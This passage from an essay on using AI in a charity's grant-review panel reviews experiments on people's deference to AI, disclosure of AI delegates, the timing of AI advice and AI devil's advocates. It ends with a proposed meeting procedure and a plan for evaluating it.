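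Models also defer more to some kinds of people than to others. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026), four models answered yes-or-no questions after reading that nine others had all given the same answer. On reading-comprehension questions, they gave the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time when nine "experts" had given it and 16 per cent when nine language models had. Answers from "friends" had about as much influence as those from language models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found some favouritism towards other AIs. Models conformed to an unlabelled majority 13.3 per cent of the time, and to a majority of AIs 17.4 per cent of the time when participants were labelled as AI or human.

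On a grant panel, an AI may therefore be more likely to favour people with impressive titles than to disregard people in general. It might give the clinician's facts more weight than the patient representative's, although no experiment here tested those two titles. The charity could check by giving the AI the same comments twice, swapping the names the second time. If the summary changes, the charity can remove the titles before the AI reads the comments.

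### Whether to disclose

Disclosing that an AI is present lets people be cautious. Secrecy can also harm human colleagues. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, people mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AI. If reviewers suspect that someone on their panel is an AI, they may discount the views of a human they have mistaken for one.

However, a label does not reliably make people careful when they need to be. The analysts in the randomised-lean trial knew they were working with an AI agent and still followed most of its choices. In the tangram game, the AI agents' wording spread even though people were at first reluctant to adopt it. In the bargaining experiment, people penalised AI-labelled players who had done nothing to deserve it.

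Disclosure can also harm the reputation of whoever uses the AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust in people and organisations. It also cites work by Rae in which AI help did not change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, but made them think its writer was less qualified.

Who is harmed depends on the AI's role. If reviewers are too sceptical of an AI adviser, the panel may lose some useful advice. If they are too sceptical of the statistician's delegate, the statistician gets a worse outcome, and so may the patients whose project the statistician supports.

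Disclosing an adviser is therefore fairly easy to justify. Disclosing a delegate is harder to justify, but hiding one would deceive colleagues, who have good reason to want to know whether the statistician actually made a promise. It would be better to disclose the delegate and reduce the penalty in other ways. The statistician could personally confirm each offer, so that colleagues know a person has committed to it. The panel could also agree on how to divide the money before anyone says who is sending a delegate.

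Alternatively, every reviewer could use a delegate. In the bargaining groups where all three players had AI labels, each earned £0.768 on average, only about 5 per cent less than players in all-human groups. Nobody could be singled out by label, but the panel would have no human reviewers in the negotiation.

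## Protecting independent judgement in the group

A charity that wants its decision to reflect its reviewers' own views can protect those views at several points in a meeting, starting before anyone has seen the AI's output.

### Writing before reading

Each reviewer can privately write down a score and reasons before seeing the AI's output or talking to colleagues. In the averaging example, this changed the decision on B from rejection to funding. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, which didn't involve AI, subjects also made mistakes much less often after writing down an answer.

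People can still give way afterwards, as the analysts in the randomised-lean trial often did. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from individuals working through medical emergencies against a countdown. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants kept 29 correct answers they had given before seeing it, and changed only two answers to a wrong one. Of the 12 people who first answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, six were wrong. But participants chose when to answer, and those who answered early may have been surer already.

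A stricter version never shows the AI's answer to the people judging. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) had one person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. Across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, this method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than a person who received the AI's advice. When the AI was right and a person disagreed, the person adopted its advice only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time.

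The same method would reduce errors in the earlier charity example. Suppose the AI and each reviewer independently misjudge 20 per cent of applications. The first reviewer and the AI agree on a wrong answer for 4 per cent of applications and disagree on 32 per cent. The second reviewer settles a fifth of those disagreements wrongly, so the charity decides 10.4 per cent of applications wrongly, compared with 20 per cent when two reviewers consult the same AI. It needs an average of only 1.32 human reviews per application.

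In the datasets, 22 to 49 per cent of cases needed the tie-breaker. Compared with ordinary advice, the method did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong, so an AI that is right only about half the time would cancel the benefit. Berger and colleagues combined answers that individuals had given separately, and no group ever met, so the evidence for writing first when an AI is involved comes from individuals. Córdova and colleagues collected private first choices before their groups talked, but they did so in every condition, so their experiment can't show whether it helped.

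Writing first has a drawback in a hidden profile: all three reviewers would write "B", and might then defend it. The charity can reduce this risk by asking for facts as well as scores, and by keeping the scores private until the reviewers have shared their facts. Writing first isn't working if first scores are suddenly much closer together than in earlier years, or if the reasons share phrases. In either case, the reviewers have probably been asking a chatbot at home, perhaps the same one.

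### Facts early, recommendation late

Most experiments on timing favour bringing the AI in early rather than keeping it quiet until people have shared what they know. In *It Depends on the Timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) gave teams a chatbot that supplied facts critical to the decision. Teams that got the facts in the first half of the task made better decisions than teams that got them in the second half. In *Early Chatbot Assistance Can Enhance Team Decision-Making*, Gurkan and Yan attribute the difference to team members sharing more varied information and combining it more when the chatbot came in early.

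*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments on advice for a prediction task. Teams that received advice early adopted it more readily and made better decisions, but they put less effort into working out the problem together. That loss of effort is acceptable only if the advice is good. An AI that has read only the application files recommends B, and a panel that adopts the recommendation early will have less reason to look for the six scattered facts in favour of A.

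The most detailed test is *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of design work. In it, 148 teams of three had 15 minutes to search for product ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review them. Some teams could use a language model only during the search, and others only during selection. Expert raters scored the work of teams with early access 0.62 standard deviations higher than that of teams with late access. With about 30 teams in each condition, the true difference could be from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. Teams with late access did not do detectably better than teams with no AI.

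Early teams collected about 20 ideas and cut them to fewer than three. Late teams reached the selection stage with about four, then started searching again and submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI. Huang and colleagues explain this with a model in which comparing a new idea takes time away from developing the old ones, so a team that is short of time keeps the new idea without comparing it. Teams were also told that quantity would count towards the score, which encouraged this. A grant panel has no such incentive, but if an AI suggested splitting the money five minutes before the vote, the panel would still have little time to examine the idea.

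A panel could therefore ask for the AI's facts and options early and its recommendation late. Waiting also lets the AI read the panel's list of facts before it makes a recommendation. With the full list, it has seven facts for A and four for B, and recommends A instead of B. The recommendation then checks the panel's reasoning but adds no evidence, so reviewers should not count it as another vote. None of these experiments compared this arrangement with others, so the case for it is an inference.

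The main drawback is the extra time, since the AI contributes twice. The separation has failed if reviewers start asking what the AI recommends while they are still collecting facts, or if the award letter contains AI text that nobody discussed.

### Limiting how much the AI says

Some group experiments have limited how often the AI speaks. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the AI wrote once after about every eight human messages, so each of the four people could speak twice in between. Córdova and colleagues had their facilitator discard its draft if anyone wrote while it was composing, and then reassess the conversation.

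Neither experiment varied its limit, so neither shows whether a limit protects anyone's judgement. A panel should limit both the frequency and the length of an AI's messages, because an AI that writes few messages can still write a large share of the words. If it sends one message for every eight human ones, it sends 11 per cent of the messages, but if its messages are three times as long, as they nearly were in Choi and colleagues' 2025 study, it writes 27 per cent of the words.

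A fixed interval also makes the AI speak at the wrong moments. One participant in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, a larger version of the eight-message experiment, complained of having to wait eight turns for the AI to speak. Letting the reviewers decide when to consult the AI would avoid this. The limit is too loose if reviewers mention fewer of their own facts than panels without AI do, and too tight if they keep reopening points that the AI could have settled in a sentence.

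### An AI that disagrees on purpose

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the favoured view. People do this with mixed results, partly because colleagues can tell that they don't mean it and partly because it can make them unpopular. An AI avoids the second problem because it has no standing with colleagues to lose.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of an AI devil's advocate, using the now long-outdated GPT-3.5. The 350 participants, in 120 groups, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and a second, deliberately flawed AI gave them recommendations. The devil's advocate challenged either that AI's recommendation or the group's majority view, and it either asked questions only at the start or joined in throughout.

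Only the advocate that challenged the AI throughout made groups significantly more accurate, by at most about 7 percentage points. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047, with four kinds of advocate to compare), and these groups improved mostly on familiar kinds of case, not on those where the flawed AI did worst. They also rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than groups without an advocate did.

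The 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues added differences in rank. It put 48 people in Korea into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", with roles assigned at random. Each group held two 20-minute text discussions, one with the AI and one without, about whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions stressed stability and the junior's stressed ambitious results, so the junior usually began as the only member holding their view. The seniors were also to decide whether the junior got a 5,000-won bonus on top of a 15,000-won gift card, although everyone received 20,000 won in the end.

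The AI, which ran on GPT-4o, summarised the emerging majority view, acknowledged it and then questioned it. A separate check stopped it from repeating itself. Participants rated each discussion out of 7:

| | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, with AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
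| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors, but psychological safety did not. The statistical model, which gives less weight to extreme ratings, estimates the juniors' gain in psychological safety at 0.14 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.4 to 0.7. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A senior found the AI useful at first but tended to ignore it as the discussion went on.

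The 2025 paper has only interview comments on whether juniors expressed more opinions. The larger version, which covers 96 people in 24 groups, measures how much they typed, but figures that match the 2025 paper's suggest that it includes the original 12 groups and so is not an independent replication. Juniors typed an average of 535 characters with the advocate and 578 without AI, and the number of messages hardly changed. The advocate apparently made juniors feel less alone without making them say more.

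In the other 12 groups, the junior could also send the AI a private objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this. Juniors' psychological safety was 3.17 in these discussions, compared with 4.25 without AI, and they felt more marginalised. Seniors had dismissed the objections, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors typed more, at 709 characters, but the increase was not significant after correction. An earlier draft, *Voice for the Voiceless*, counts the private messages as part of the juniors' contribution, so those messages may account for some of the increase.

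Across all conditions, about 80 per cent of decisions matched the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the advocate improved any decision. It does show that people with little power can be more satisfied with a discussion even when their seniors usually get their way, but their satisfaction doesn't prove that anyone listened to them. The facilitator that improved decisions in Córdova and colleagues' study sometimes played devil's advocate, but nobody can separate the effect of doing so from the effects of its other messages.

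For the grant panel, I would aim the advocate at the AI's recommendation, as in the one version that raised accuracy, and give it the panel's list of facts so that its objections are specific. I would have any reviewer who really disagrees speak in person or ask the chair to raise the point. Using the advocate takes time and loses some goodwill. It has stopped working when nobody answers its objections or when the answers never mention a fact.

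### Recording reasons and overrides

A record can show whether reviewers changed their minds for a reason. Each reviewer notes what decided the final score and where that consideration came from, and anyone who overrides the AI or the panel says why. The charity should also ask reviewers who follow the AI for their reasons, because agreeing takes less effort if only dissenters have to write an explanation.

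The evidence for keeping such a record is indirect. Huang and colleagues used their software's logs to trace late AI text that entered submissions without appearing in the team's chat, but they didn't test whether keeping a record would have changed what teams did. The randomised-lean trial found that stated reasons are incomplete, so the record also needs the dated scores.

The charity will need years to learn whether overrides are wise. If seven of ten turn out well, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. And if the panel overrides the AI to fund A instead of B, the charity can never compare A's results with what B would have achieved. Reviewers may also write defensively if they expect an unsuccessful applicant to read the form. A run of identical explanations, or a year without an override, suggests that reviewers are filling in the form without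 thinking.

### The panel's procedure

The programme officer chairs, and the director stays away until the panel has finished. Everyone knows which contributions come from an AI.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the meeting | Each reviewer reads both applications without AI help, privately scores A and B out of 100, and lists the facts that matter, marking any that are not in the files. The chair collects the scores and shows them to nobody. |
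| 0–15 minutes | Reviewers read out their facts, starting with those only they know. The chair puts them on a shared list. Nobody states a preference. |
| 15–20 minutes | The AI adds facts from published research, with sources, and any option the panel has missed. It recommends nothing. The chair strikes out repeats. |
| 20–35 minutes | Reviewers discuss the projects. The AI speaks only when asked, at most three times and in no more than 80 words each time. |
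| 35–40 minutes | Reviewers privately score again. The AI then gives a recommendation based on the full list. |
| 40–50 minutes | A devil's advocate raises two objections to that recommendation, and a reviewer answers each one. |
| 50–60 minutes | Reviewers privately score a third time and write down which facts decided it and who supplied them. The chair reads out the scores, and the panel agrees on an award. |
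| Afterwards | The director receives the award, all three sets of scores and a note of when each reviewer first saw AI output. A director who overrules the panel writes down why. |

Nobody has tested this combination, and the time limits are guesses that a charity should adjust. One warning sign of deference is a reviewer's third score moving towards the AI's recommendation when the reviewer gives no new fact or argument on the form. The charity might decide in advance that the AI will stop making recommendations if more than a third of the moves towards its recommendations are unexplained in two successive funding rounds.

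Deciding whether to keep the AI at all requires a comparison. Panels could replay past applications whose results the charity knows, some without AI, some with only the AI's facts, and some with the whole procedure:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole procedure leads to fewer serious mistakes than the AI's facts alone | Keep the procedure |
| The AI's facts help, but its recommendation adds nothing | Drop the recommendation and the devil's advocate |
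| Reviewers mention fewer facts that only they know when the AI is in the meeting | Replace the AI's part in the meeting with a written list of facts |
| Panels with AI do no better than panels without it, or make more of the mistakes the charity most wants to avoid | Remove the AI |

With a dozen panels, the charity will detect only large differences, so it should also decide beforehand what to do if the result is unclear. In that case, I would give the AI the smaller role. The charity can add a recommendation later, but once reviewers have read one, it can't find out what they would have thought without it.
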